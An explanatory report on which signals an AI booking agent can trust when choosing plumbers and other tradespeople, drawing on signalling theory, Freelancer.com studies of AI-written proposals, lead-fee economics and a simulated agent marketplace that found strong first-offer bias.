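# Which signals an AI agent should trust when choosing a tradesperson

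## What an agent has to find out about a tradesperson

In this report, an AI agent is an AI system that searches for businesses, contacts them, and recommends or books one for its user. People now use such agents to hire tradespeople, the people or firms that do skilled work on homes, such as plumbers, electricians and roofers. The agent cannot observe the quality of the work before the job, but it can observe signals, which are anything that may carry information about that quality, such as how fast a business replies, its reviews, its licence record, its price and its claims about itself. It is hard to know how well each signal predicts the quality of the work.

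Suppose a user writes: "My water heater is leaking. Please get it replaced this week." The agent contacts three plumbers (all fictional), and by the next day it has this:

| | Plumber A | Plumber B | Plumber C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | after two minutes | after five hours | the next day |
| Reviews | 4.8 stars from 40 reviews, 30 of them from the last two months | 4.7 stars from 180 reviews over six years | 5.0 stars from 6 reviews |
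| Licence | a number printed on its website | active, under the same business name | active |
| Quote | $900 | $1,700, itemised | $1,600, no items |

Plumber A is the fastest and by far the cheapest, and its rating is slightly better than B's. An agent that ranks on those three things books A. A careful person would probably hesitate, because A's price is little more than half of B's and nobody has looked up A's licence number yet. For B and C, the agent has read the entry at the state licensing board, so it has a verified record, meaning a fact taken from the body that issues it. For A, it has only A's website. A isn't necessarily a bad plumber. It could be a new firm with low overheads and a good phone system, and the agent has to work out how likely that is compared with worse explanations.

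### Quality that stays hidden

Economists sort the qualities of a purchase by when the buyer can check them. Phillip Nelson (1970), in *Information and Consumer Behavior*, separated search qualities, which a buyer can inspect before paying, from experience qualities, which a buyer learns only through use. Michael Darby and Edi Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence qualities, which a buyer cannot judge at reasonable cost even afterwards. One of their examples is the removal of an appendix, after which the patient feels the same whether or not the organ was diseased.

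A water heater job has qualities of all these kinds. The quoted price and the appointment time are search qualities. Whether the plumber turns up, whether there is hot water on Friday and whether the floor stays dry are experience qualities. But the customer may not be able to tell whether the tank needed replacing at all. Sometimes a leak comes from a valve or fitting that costs a few dollars, and the customer will never find out once the plumber has taken the old tank away. The customer may also never find out about a gas flue that draws badly or a relief valve with no proper discharge pipe, since these may do no harm for years. A service is a credence good if the buyer cannot tell, even afterwards, whether it was needed or properly done, and much home repair is at least partly a credence good.

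Customers report what they experienced, so a long run of good reviews is decent evidence that a plumber is punctual and polite and leaves the hot water working, but much weaker evidence that the flue is safe. An agent that learned from its own users' satisfaction would have the same gap in its knowledge, because a user who bought a new tank they didn't need will still be satisfied if they have plenty of hot water.

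### What makes a signal informative

A signal is informative when it turns up more often among sound providers than among unsound ones. The likelihood ratio measures how much more often:

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{\text{share of sound providers that show the signal}}{\text{share of unsound providers that show it}}$$

The agent multiplies the odds that a provider is sound by the ratio of how often sound providers show a signal to how often unsound ones do. For example, many US cities require a permit to replace a water heater, and a plumber who plans to skip the inspection has a reason to leave the permit out of the quote. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 60 of every 100 sound plumbers mention the permit and 15 of every 100 unsound ones do. The ratio is 60/15 = 4, so a quote that mentions the permit moves an agent that started at even odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. If the quote omits the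 permit, the ratio is 40/85, or about 0.47, which lowers even odds to about 32%.

The agent's starting estimate matters as much as the ratio. Where nine plumbers in ten are sound, the same mention of a permit only raises the agent's confidence that a plumber is sound from 90% to about 97%. The ratio also differs between markets and changes over time. If plumbers learn that agents look for the word "permit", the unsound ones will start to write it and the ratio will fall towards 1, which researchers call proxy failure.

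A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what the user wants, as a star rating is for sound work. Cheap talk is a claim that is equally easy to make whether it is true or false. "Quality work at fair prices" presumably appears on the websites of good and bad plumbers at about the same rate, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the agent should not change its estimate of the plumber. The opposite is a costly signal, which a good provider can send more easily than a bad one. Plumber A's printed licence number falls between the two, because anyone can type a number, but a false one exposes the firm to anyone who looks it up. The agent can settle the matter by looking it up, which is a better use of its time than estimating how often printed numbers are genuine.

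### What agents do in this market in late 2026

On 4 November 2026, Google added booking links for home services to AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine, for users in the United States. In the announcement, quoted by Schwartz (2026) in *Google AI Mode With Home Services Booking Integration*, Google's Robby Stein named Angi, Thumbtack, Housecall Pro and Jobber as partners, with ServiceTitan to follow. Southern (2026) reported the same day, in *Google AI Mode Adds Booking & Quote Links For Home Services*, that the links lead to quote pages as well as booking pages. Google's AI assistant, Gemini, already had a connection to Angi by August. Komando (2026), in *How to use Gemini to find a plumber or book a doctor*, recommended this connection to readers looking for a plumber.

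Stein illustrated the launch with an emergency at his home, where the main plumbing line had backed up. He said AI Mode "compared local pricing, checked reviews, and made recommendations based on my situation", and a "great plumber" came right out. It made sense to care about speed with water rising in the house. But he mentions checks of price and reviews, not of a licence, and he judges the plumber by what a customer can experience. Someone whose water heater is dripping into a bucket has more time to choose, and a wrong choice is harder to notice.

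The partners run two sorts of business. Angi and Thumbtack are lead marketplaces, which sell customers' enquiries to tradespeople. Housecall Pro and Jobber sell software that firms use to run their calendars and invoices, and a booking made through them typically lands on the contractor's own calendar, as Map Observer's *Google AI Search Home Services Booking* (2026) explains. Jobber (2026) presented the link with AI Mode to service businesses as a new channel for acquiring customers. Roland Ligtenberg, a co-founder of Housecall Pro, summed up his company's view of the customer as "Speed wins in the trades." According to Housecall Pro's announcement, which appears in IT Business Net's *Housecall Pro Integrates with AI Mode in Google Search* (2026), firms will be able to display their real-time availability, "verified reviews" and service area, but the list does not include a licence record.

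Other agents phone businesses. Google launched AI calls to local businesses in July 2025, at first in 45 states, according to PYMNTS's *Google Adds AI-Powered Local Business Calling to Search*. The user confirms the request, and the system calls businesses for prices and availability, then gives the user all the answers together; businesses can opt out, as Search Engine Journal reported at the time. Google tells businesses that a customer may receive their service quote by email or text after such a call. Google's Ask Maps also began looking for appointments and calling local firms in November 2026, according to Southern (2026) in *Google's Ask Maps Starts Finding Appointments & Calling Businesses*.

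A phone call of this kind collects a price and a date, and both are less exact than they seem. For many jobs, a plumber who has not seen the house can honestly give only a range or a fee for coming to look, so a single low quote may come from the firm that has thought least about the job. An unanswered call is also hard to interpret. Scorpion, a marketing firm that sells to home service businesses and so has an interest in alarming them, warns that Google lists those that do not pick up under "Businesses we couldn't reach". *Invoca packages AI agents as Google bills missed LSA calls* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Invoca, another vendor, found that only 52% of calls to home services businesses reach a person. If that figure is roughly right, an agent that drops every firm it cannot reach on the first try drops a large part of the market, probably including some one-person businesses whose owner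 was busy on a job.

A quick answer may come from software rather than a plumber. For $30 a month, the review site Yelp sells businesses an AI agent that replies to enquiries (Rijo, 2026, *Yelp charges $30 a month for AI agent*). Yelp also lets customers schedule directly with contractors through ServiceTitan and Housecall Pro (Contractor, 2026).

Personal agents can do the most, because they can act across whatever accounts a user connects. CBS News' *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks* describes Megan Roszak, a San Francisco executive coach whose agent booked an appointment with the electric company, saving her an estimated 40 minutes by her own account. That task was easy in one respect, because the agent had no provider to choose. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases. *Fortune*'s *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta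 Muse* (December 2026) reported that the company had opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. An agent with those powers could handle the water heater request from the first search to the deposit without the user seeing B's or C's quote.

### How lead fees shape the list of names

An agent can compare only the plumbers it finds, and money affects which ones it finds. A lead fee is what a business pays for a lead, which is an enquiry from a possible customer.

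Google's Local Services Ads, which advertise tradespeople, charge the business when a customer gets in touch from the ad, according to *Connect with Local Services providers*. The business owes the fee whether or not a job follows. Some providers come in through partner companies, and Google labels them with the partner's name. The 2024 version of Google's rules, *How leads work*, said that Google charged for each valid lead and that an ad would stop appearing for the rest of the month once the business had reached its monthly maximum. Under such a rule, a customer who searches on the 28th may get a different list from one who searches on the 3rd, for reasons unrelated to the quality of the tradespeople's work. Rijo reports that since 1 October 2026 Google has also billed for unanswered calls in business hours if the caller stays on the line for more than 20 seconds, which gives firms another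 reason to buy software that answers for them.

The fees also end up in prices. Suppose a lead costs $60 and a plumber wins one job for every four leads. Each job then costs the plumber $240 in lead fees, which the plumber recovers by charging the customer more or spending less on the work. Agents could make this worse. A person might ask three firms for a quote, while an agent can easily ask ten. If every contact is a paid lead, the ten firms together pay $600 in fees for one water heater job. Google's pricing already accounts for this in part. According to the 2026 version of its *How leads work*, the price of a message lead depends on how likely the customer is to book, and one factor is whether the customer has contacted other advertisers.

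Housecall Pro advertises its link with AI Mode as "One request, one Pro, no lead fee, no bidding war." This is attractive for plumbers but more mixed for customers, who lose the chance to learn from competing bids that one plumber would charge $900 and another $1,700. Plumbers also still have to pay for Housecall Pro's software, because the listing comes at no additional cost to firms that already use it but, Ligtenberg says, is not available on its own. Similarly, booking through Local Services Ads works only with scheduling partners that Google supports, according to Google's *About booking leads in Local Services Ads*. Adegbola (2026) reported in *Google expands direct booking for Local Services Ads* that Google expanded this group to more than 500 partners in August. Whether an agent can book a plumber in one step can therefore depend on which calendar software the plumber uses.

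Google says that serious or repeated negative feedback can lower a provider's Local Services ranking or remove it from the rankings, so paid lists do some screening, at least for the qualities that customers can experience. But even if firms can't pay to rank higher, a fee to appear is enough to skew the result, because the agent compares only the firms that paid it. Firms with full calendars and plenty of word-of-mouth work have the least reason to pay, and some of them are full because they are good. Advertising is also moving into AI answers. In May 2026, Google's *A new generation of ads for the AI era of Search* (2026) introduced new ad formats for AI Mode.

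In the water heater case, Plumber A could well be the only one of the three with a "Book" button. To include B and C, an agent may have to look elsewhere, such as in the licensing board's public register, and then call them more than once. It should also tell the user which names came through a paid channel, since the user has no other way to know.

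## Written proposals on Freelancer.com and the theory of costly signals

The plumbers an agent contacts mostly reply in text. Suppose Plumber C's reply names the make of the leaking heater, asks whether it is in a garage and mentions that the old flue may need work. A few years ago, such a reply showed at least that someone had read the request and spent a few minutes on it. Software can now write it in seconds. Detailed measurements of how this affects a market come from Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire programmers and other remote workers based on a price and a short written proposal. These measurements are easier to interpret if we know why a few minutes of writing was ever evidence of anything.

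### When a signal separates good providers from bad ones

Michael Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, showed that employers could sensibly pay more for educated workers even if education taught them nothing useful. In his example, some workers produce 1 unit of value for an employer and others produce 2, and the employer cannot tell them apart when hiring. An amount of education *y* costs a less productive worker *y* but a more productive worker only *y*/2, because the more productive worker finds studying easier. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Reaching the threshold raises a worker's pay by 1. The education needed costs a less productive worker 1.5, which is more than the raise, and a more productive worker 0.75, which is less. So only the more productive workers study, and employers find that each worker produces as much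 as they are paid.

For a tradesperson, the condition is:

$$\text{cost to a sound provider} < \text{gain from being believed} < \text{cost to an unsound provider}$$

Both halves of the condition have to hold. If Spence's employers lowered the threshold to 0.8, everyone would study, and if they raised it to 2.5, nobody would, so in either case education would no longer distinguish between workers. The condition also requires the signal's cost to differ between the two kinds of provider, so even an expensive signal can be uninformative to the agent.

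Cheap talk has no such difference. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that how much a listener can learn from messages that cost the sender nothing depends on how closely the two sides' interests agree. In their standard example, the sender knows a number between 0 and 1, the listener has to guess it, and the sender wants the guess to be too high by a fixed amount. If that amount is a quarter or more, the listener can learn nothing from any message. If it is smaller, the sender can credibly convey roughly where the number lies, such as whether it is high or low, but never the exact number.

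Every plumber wants the agent to think their work is good, so the claim "quality work" is worthless as evidence. "We don't install gas heaters" is just as easy to write, but the agent can generally believe it, because a plumber has little to gain from turning away work they could do. An agent can therefore use such easily written statements to learn which jobs a plumber takes and when they are available.

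### A warranty that separates plumbers and one that doesn't

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a plumber whom customers believe to be sound earns an extra $150 per job. A callback, an unpaid return visit to fix faulty work, costs the plumber $600. Sound plumbers make callbacks on 5% of their jobs and unsound plumbers on 40%. Honouring a warranty then costs a sound plumber 0.05 × $600 = $30 per job and an unsound plumber 0.40 × $600 = $240. The extra $150 covers the sound plumber's cost but not the unsound plumber's, so only the sound plumber offers a warranty, and an agent that sees one can infer that the plumber is sound.

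Now suppose customers manage to enforce the warranty only one time in four, because firms ignore their calls or blame the manufacturer. The expected costs fall to $7.50 and $60. Both are below $150, so both plumbers offer the warranty. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the agent learns nothing from the offer, even though the wording on the two websites may be the same as before. With these numbers, the warranty separates the plumbers only if customers can enforce it more than 62.5% of the time, because 0.625 × $240 = $150.

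Agents can also spoil a good signal by rewarding it too heavily. If they start to favour plumbers with warranties, the gain from offering one might rise from $150 to $300 per job. An unsound plumber would then accept the full $240 cost, and the warranty would no longer distinguish sound plumbers from unsound ones, even with perfect enforcement.

### What the records of Freelancer.com show

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted on Freelancer.com between January 2021 and July 2024, and the 2.7 million applications workers sent for them. The data cover nearly two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and more than a year and a half after. In April 2023, Freelancer.com added a button that writes a proposal from the job description and the worker's profile, and employers cannot see who used it.

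To measure how tailored a proposal was, Galdin and Silbert had a language model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, score it 0, 1 or 2 on nine criteria. Five of these concern the particular job, for example whether the worker has clearly read the post and understands how complex the task is. The other four concern general quality, such as clear English and evidence of relevant experience. The score is

$$s = \frac{18}{28}\left(2\sum_{i=1}^{5}\text{custom}_i + \sum_{k=1}^{4}\text{generic}_k\right)$$

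where the job-specific criteria count double and the fraction puts the result on a scale from 0 to 18. If less than 4% of the text differed from another proposal by the same worker, the job-specific criteria counted as zero. In a check on a small sample, the model's scores differed from a human reader's no more than two human readers' scores differed from each other.

Even before ChatGPT, tailoring a proposal took little time, as workers applied about a minute and a half after opening a job post, on average. But the same worker scored higher on the proposals that took longer, and among hired workers, those who had spent longer were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Employers valued the job-specific part of the score and showed no detectable interest in general polish. This is roughly what Spence's theory predicts, though the effort involved was only a minute or two of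 attention.

| | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average tailoring score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut that raised the chance of being hired as much as a one-standard-deviation higher score | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Increase in the chance of a five-star finish for each extra point of score | 1.6 percentage points | 0.25 points, not distinguishable from zero |

In the later period, proposals written with the platform's button averaged 11.9, a score few workers had reached by hand. According to the paper's abstract, employers had a high willingness to pay for tailoring before language models "but not after". This overstates the fall, because employers would still pay $14.85 for it, 58% of the earlier amount.

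The score no longer predicted a good result, so it is less clear what employers got for that money. The comparison covers only workers whom employers hired, and the later group is much smaller (1,659 against 8,185), but the estimate is precise enough to rule out a link as strong as the earlier one. An agent that learned what to value from employers' past choices would probably pick up the same outdated habit of valuing the score.

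After ChatGPT's release, the time a worker spent on an application still predicted whether they would finish the job with a five-star rating, almost as strongly as before. But employers could no longer tell from a proposal how much time it had taken. Among proposals written with the button, those that took longer had lower scores on average. A five-star rating is the employer's opinion, so these data have the same limitation as reviews of plumbers.

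### What Galdin and Silbert simulated

All of those results come from the platform's records. The paper's estimates of which workers lose and gain come from a simulation, because the records contain no direct measure of ability. Galdin and Silbert inferred it with a structural model, which is a set of equations for how workers and employers choose. In the model, a worker of ability *a* who puts effort *e* into a proposal bears a cost of

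$$C(e;a) = \frac{e^2}{2\exp(a)}$$

so one more unit of ability makes the same effort about 63% cheaper. This is Spence's difference in costs, and here it is an assumption. Each worker chooses a price and an amount of effort, weighing the chance of getting the job against the cost of applying. Effort and luck together produce the tailoring score. Employers estimate ability from the score and then choose the best combination of ability, price and visible characteristics such as reputation. If workers choose sensibly, their actual prices and efforts reveal what their ability and costs must have been.

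Using only data from before ChatGPT, Galdin and Silbert estimated that employers would pay about $52 for one standard deviation more ability. The tailoring score correlated with ability at 0.55, so it was a noisy but useful guide. A worker's reputation, country and speed in finding the job together explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. More able workers also tended to have slightly higher costs of doing the job.

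They then simulated a market in which writing takes no effort, so proposals are uninformative. Workers compete on price, and employers can judge ability only from visible characteristics. Employers hire workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. The average winning bid falls by about 5%. Workers who are both very able and very expensive suffer the largest drop, 24%, since they can no longer show why they charge more. Plumber B, with its $1,700 quote, would be in a similar position if an agent compared only prices and star ratings.

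The direction of this result is believable, but the sizes of the effects depend on a narrow definition of ability. The model measures ability by how easily a worker can put effort into a proposal, so an excellent programmer who hates writing would count as a weak one. The simulation also removes the signal completely, whereas real employers still gave it some weight in 2024. The total value that employers and workers get from the market falls by only 1%, and employers come out slightly ahead because lower prices make up for weaker workers. Employers' small gain may not carry over to home repair, where a badly installed gas heater can cost a household far more than it saved on the quote.

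### How other studies of cover letters compare

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied the same button on Freelancer.com but compared workers whose membership plans included it with workers whose plans did not. Their data cover 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs between January and September 2023. They measured tailoring by the words a cover letter shared with the job post, giving more weight to unusual ones. Using the button raised this measure by 1.3 standard deviations. Workers who had previously sent the most generic letters gained the most from access to it, which narrowed the differences that employers had relied on.

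In this market, a callback means that the employer opens a private chat with the applicant. After the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52% (51% in the 2025 version of the paper). It fell by 70% for letters written with the button and by 36% for other letters. Some applicants who didn't use the button may have used ChatGPT, but those who wrote their letters entirely themselves probably also lost part of their advantage. Employers who had hired on the platform before discounted tailored letters by 51%, compared with 29% for newcomers.

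Employers relied more on work history instead. The link between a worker's reputation score and callbacks grew by 22%. Cui and colleagues found no change in the share of jobs filled, the number of jobs completed or wages over the five months after the launch. This is consistent with the simulated fall in wages, because the real signal had only weakened and employers could use another one. Reputation was a reasonable substitute, since in Galdin and Silbert's data it predicted five-star finishes both before and after ChatGPT. But relying on it favours established workers, and an agent that did the same would favour Plumber B, with 180 reviews, over Plumber C, with six. The agent would also depend on reviews, which AI can write as easily as proposals.

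Two sets of experiments complicate the idea that AI simply destroys written signals. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright (2026) asked 343 people to write job applications or start-up pitches in a field they knew and in one they did not, each time without ChatGPT and then with it. Another 801 people with experience of hiring or investing judged how likely each writer was to be an expert. The researchers knew whether each writer was an expert, which researchers in the Freelancer.com studies did not. On average, access to ChatGPT increased the evaluators' errors by 4% to 9% and made them 6% to 9% keener on costlier evidence, such as a background check.

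For writers from countries where English is not the main language, though, ChatGPT made the evaluators more accurate. According to Cowgill and colleagues, the effect depends on whether AI helps novices or experts more. If it lifts novices to the level of experts, evaluators can no longer tell them apart, but if it helps experts more, the gap widens. An expert with limited English knows what needs to be said and can use ChatGPT to say it, while a novice with limited English has trouble with both. The same could be true of an experienced electrician who writes poorly in the customer's language. An agent that marked down every message that seemed AI-written would penalise that electrician for no good reason.

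It would probably also guess wrong about which messages those are. Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues (2026), in *Labor Market Signals*, asked 137 students at two Dutch universities to write a cover letter to one of four large companies, and gave some of them access to ChatGPT. In a second experiment, 401 recruiters did no better than chance at telling which letters had been written with its help. Access to ChatGPT improved the letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not get the students more interviews. It mostly improved standard passages such as the introduction, while recruiters cared more about the applicant's motivation, which it did not improve. On Freelancer.com, by contrast, access to the button raised callbacks by about 5%, although Cui and colleagues consider that estimate fragile.

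The Dutch students used GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than the models of late 2026, so the finding that AI cannot help with the personal part of a letter probably no longer holds. Plumbers' messages are also shorter than cover letters and leave less room for anything personal. None of these studies covered tradespeople, but Wright told Columbia Business School that the findings are relevant to nearly any field "where persuasion and expertise intersect", including sales. An agent is safest assuming that a well-tailored reply is almost no evidence of the quality of a plumber's work. The reply may still contain details worth checking, such as a licence number or a promise to obtain the permit.

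### Which signals from tradespeople still meet the condition

A signal that software can't produce, such as a site visit, may still reveal little about honesty. Suppose a visit costs any plumber $80 in time and fuel and leads to a job one time in three. A sound plumber who makes $400 on the job expects to earn about $133 from the visit. A plumber who sells unnecessary work and makes $700 expects about $233. Both will come, and the dishonest plumber has more reason to. Willingness to visit therefore fails Spence's condition as a sign of honesty, although it does screen out firms that never meant to do the job. The visit is useful mainly because it produces a quote based on the actual heater and a written diagnosis that another plumber can check.

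In an interview for Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin suggested that an employer could hire someone for the first 10% of a job and see how it goes before offering the rest. This would suit renovating a bathroom or rewiring several rooms better than replacing a leaking heater, which a plumber has to do all at once.

A **warranty** is a reliable signal if customers can enforce it often enough, so the agent should look for features that make enforcement likely. A written warranty that covers labour, lasts a stated time and is backed by an insurer or manufacturer is much harder to escape than "satisfaction guaranteed". Even a strong warranty covers only faults that customers discover before it expires, so it costs nothing to a plumber who leaves a flue drawing badly without anyone noticing, or who replaces a tank unnecessarily.

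A **bond** is a promise by a surety company to pay customers' valid claims up to a limit, after which the surety recovers the money from the contractor. Sureties tend to charge more for contractors with poor credit or past claims, but the difference is usually too small to deter unsound ones. Suppose a sound plumber pays $200 a year for a bond, an unsound one pays $1,000, and each does 200 jobs. The bond costs them $1 and $5 per job, while the gain in the warranty example was $150, so both would buy it. The bond separates them only if the surety refuses the unsound plumber. Where the law requires every licensed contractor to carry the same bond, it adds no information beyond the licence, which may itself be a costly signal, depending on what it takes to get and keep one. A bond can still strengthen a warranty if it covers the fault, because the customer can claim from the surety when the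 plumber stops answering. This raises the enforcement rate on which the warranty depends.

**Years under one name** come closest to meeting the condition without any promise from the plumber. A firm with a bad record loses work for as long as customers can find its complaints and court judgments, but it can escape them fairly cheaply by closing and reopening under a new name. A sound firm has no such reason to change its name and would lose its good reputation by doing so. A long history under one name is therefore more common among sound firms, at least for faults that customers notice and report. An agent can check the dates in the business register and the licence record instead of accepting "family-owned since 1987" from a website. It should also check whether the licence still names the same responsible person, because a buyer can take over an old firm and keep its name.

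A short history is much weaker evidence against a firm than a long one is for it. A firm with a short history may be a sound business that just started, or one that changed its name to escape its past. To tell them apart, the agent can search older licence records for the owner's name and address. If Plumber A's owner held a licence under another business name until last spring, the agent should find out why that business closed before booking the $900 job.

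## Response speed in a simulated market for contractors

Plumber A answered the water heater enquiry after two minutes, about five hours before B and a day before C. An agent that takes the first acceptable offer would book A without seeing the other two quotes. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) found that AI agents usually buy this way. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, built a simulated market in which AI agents buy from other AI agents, and one version is a market for contractors.

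### How the simulated market works

Each customer and each business has its own AI agent. The customer's agent can search for businesses, message them and pay them. The business's agent answers questions and sends proposals that list items and prices. At the start, the customer's agent doesn't know which businesses can meet the customer's request or what they charge, so it has to ask.

The researchers generated all the data themselves, for Mexican restaurants in one version and contractors in the other. In the contractor version, a customer wants one to three services, plus one or two attributes such as a background-checked crew or multilingual staff. The smaller market has 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger has 100 customers and 300 businesses. The customer's agent has to maximise the customer's utility:

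$$U_{ij} = V_i \times F_{ij} - P_j$$

Here $V_i$ is the value to customer *i* of having the need met, the fit $F_{ij}$ is 1 if transaction *j* includes everything the customer required and 0 otherwise, and $P_j$ is the price. The researchers set $V_i$ at twice the average price of the requested items. If the average price of the water heater job is the mean of the three quotes, $1,400, its value is $2,800. Booking A then scores $2,800 − $900 = $1,900 and booking B scores $1,100. If the user required an active licence and A did not have one, the fit would be 0 and booking A would score −$900.

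The formula has no term for workmanship. A contractor in this market either offers a service or doesn't, and never carries out the work. So when the paper's abstract describes "10-30x advantages for response speed over quality", quality can only mean a better fit or a lower price. An agent with a perfect score would still book Plumber A, as long as A met the stated requirements.

The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and some smaller models with public weights. When the researchers gave each agent the three businesses that best matched its request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the market's maximum total utility. Agents did worse when they had to write their own search queries and page through the results. The proprietary models still beat a simulated buyer that always took the cheapest business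 with the right items and never asked about attributes, so asking businesses questions can help.

### How often agents took the first offer

Bansal and colleagues tested the effects of a business's position in the search results and the timing of its proposal separately. To test position, they listed three identical businesses and changed only their order. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often. Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, chose the last business in the list 57.1% of the time for restaurants and 66.7% for contractors.

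The order in which proposals arrived mattered far more. Every model showed first-proposal bias, a tendency to accept the first offer it receives without comparing later ones. Depending on the model and the market, agents chose the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time, and most almost never chose the third. The paper reports a 10- to 30-fold advantage for replying first. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first proposal every time in some conditions. The least biased result was GPT-4.1's in the contractor market, where it chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5.

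These rates are probably imprecise, because 60% and 13.3% are what 9 and 2 purchases out of 15 would give, so the samples may have been very small. If the competing businesses were identical, as they were in the search test, the customers lost nothing when their agents took the first offer. But the agents were instructed to meet every requirement at the lowest price, and an agent that paid at once couldn't have known that the later offers would be no better.

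The two tests' results probably differ because search results arrive together, so a model reads the whole list before it acts. Proposals arrive one at a time, and after each one the agent must either pay, which finishes the task, or wait. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the agents settled for the first acceptable offer without really comparing offers, and they warn that businesses in such a market would gain more from faster replies than from better offers.

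### Longer lists of businesses led to worse purchases

Agents bought worse when Bansal and colleagues increased the number of search results from 3 to 100. In the larger restaurant market, total utility fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Microsoft's summary of the project reports that utility with Sonnet 4 fell from 1,800 units to 600. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its result probably understates what the model could do.

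Most models contacted only a few businesses, however long the list was. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted more as the list grew but didn't make better purchases. The paper's tentative explanation is that a long list leads an agent into more conversations with unsuitable businesses, so more of the early proposals are poor, and the agent accepts one of them. If this is right, giving an agent ten plumbers to contact could make its choice worse unless it waits for their answers.

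In another experiment, some businesses put invented awards, certifications or customer numbers in their descriptions. These claims had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and little effect on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but weaker models paid these businesses more often. Newer models aren't necessarily less susceptible. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) reports that adding a prestigious affiliation to an option reduced the accuracy of Gemini 3 Pro, which is newer than any model in the Microsoft study, by up to 32.5%.

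### Whether newer models still favour the first offer

Newer models have replaced all those that Bansal and colleagues tested, and nobody seems to have published a rerun on 2026 models. The 60% to 100% range describes how agents behaved in 2025 and may be wrong for agents in use today. But the larger models in this test did no better than the small ones, so there is little reason to assume that more capable models do better now.

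Related tests suggest that order still matters. *PriceBench* (2026) measures how AI booking agents weigh price, quality and brand, but a model must first pass a check for the first-proposal effect. If a model simply takes whatever comes first, its choices can't be used to measure the weight it gives to price. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) also reports a strong bias towards early options among AI shoppers.

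In the trading experiments of *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), the first offer in a market pulled later offers towards it. It influenced even agents on the other side of the market, who had not yet made an offer and could have opened with a more aggressive one. Quotes could have a similar effect. An agent that reads A's $900 quote first may see B's $1,700 as overpriced, although C's $1,600 suggests that A's price is the unusual one.

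The wording of the request may matter too. *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices when product details were costly* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a test of eight models by Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University. The agents were less likely to find the lowest unit price when the instruction was vague and looking at product details carried an artificial cost. "Please get it replaced this week" is a vague instruction, and each further quote takes an agent more time and messages. A user could instead write, "Get three quotes for the same job before you book anything."

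### What a two-minute reply can tell a user

A fast reply from a person shows that the firm checks its messages and probably has someone free to talk, which matters a great deal if water is coming through the ceiling. A fast reply may also be weak evidence that the firm is well organised, and so perhaps more likely to turn up on time and send a correct invoice.

It's much harder to see why a fast reply would predict a safe flue. Plumber B may have taken five hours because its owner was busy on another job, and Plumber A may have replied in two minutes because it employs a good receptionist or because it has no work. Reply speed doesn't distinguish between these explanations, so it should barely change the agent's estimate of A's workmanship.

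The simulation can't show whether contractors who reply quickly do better work, because it doesn't include the work itself. On Freelancer.com, programmers who took longer over their applications tended to get better ratings. Programming is only loosely comparable to trades such as plumbing, but the result doesn't support treating speed as a sign of skill.

The content of a reply may be more useful than its timing. AIM Research's *Yelp Now Has AI That Answers Calls and Converts Lost Leads* describes badges that Yelp introduced in 2025 for the quality of businesses' responses. A language model checks whether a business states its availability, gives a price range and asks relevant questions, or only sends a generic answer such as "Call us". Businesses that consistently do well earn a label such as "Excellent". A plumber who asks whether the heater runs on gas or electricity can give a more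 accurate quote than one who doesn't ask. But the badge is based on the conversation before the job, and automation has already made such conversations easier to produce.

### When software sends the reply

Yelp announced Smart Lead Reply, the $30-a-month agent that answers enquiries, on 20 October 2026 and planned to release it in November. Plumbers, roofers, electricians and movers are among the businesses that can buy it. According to Rijo, the software replies at once in the message thread, using information from the business's Yelp account and page. It asks the customer questions chosen by the owner, gathers details of the job and decides whether the enquiry is worth pursuing. It then sends the customer a link to book a time in the business's calendar. The owner receives a record of the conversation and can take over. Yelp has not said how often the software makes mistakes.

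With such a tool, a reply within seconds shows mainly that the firm pays $30 a month. The fee is tiny compared with the profit on one water heater and is the same for good and bad plumbers, so a fast reply is not a costly signal. The software can also provide the price range, availability and relevant questions that count toward Yelp's badges. An automatic reply may still be useful if it links to an accurate calendar, because the agent can then see when a plumber could come.

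Yelp is one of several companies that sell such tools. Localogy's *Automated Lead Response* (2026) called automatic replies the fastest-growing use of AI in small-business software in February, and its examples included a link between Yelp and Housecall Pro. LSArespond, which automates replies to enquiries from Google's Local Services Ads, handled more than 115,000 leads in August by its own count (Rijo, 2026, *LSArespond tops 2,000 users as Google moves Local Services Ads into PMax*). Even a quickly answered phone call proves little, because an AI may be answering. *Yelp and Hatch put OpenAI's GPT-Live-1 into voice AI* (Rijo, 2026) describes a voice model that callers can interrupt and that follows them when they switch languages mid-sentence. Home service firms and restaurants were the first to use it.

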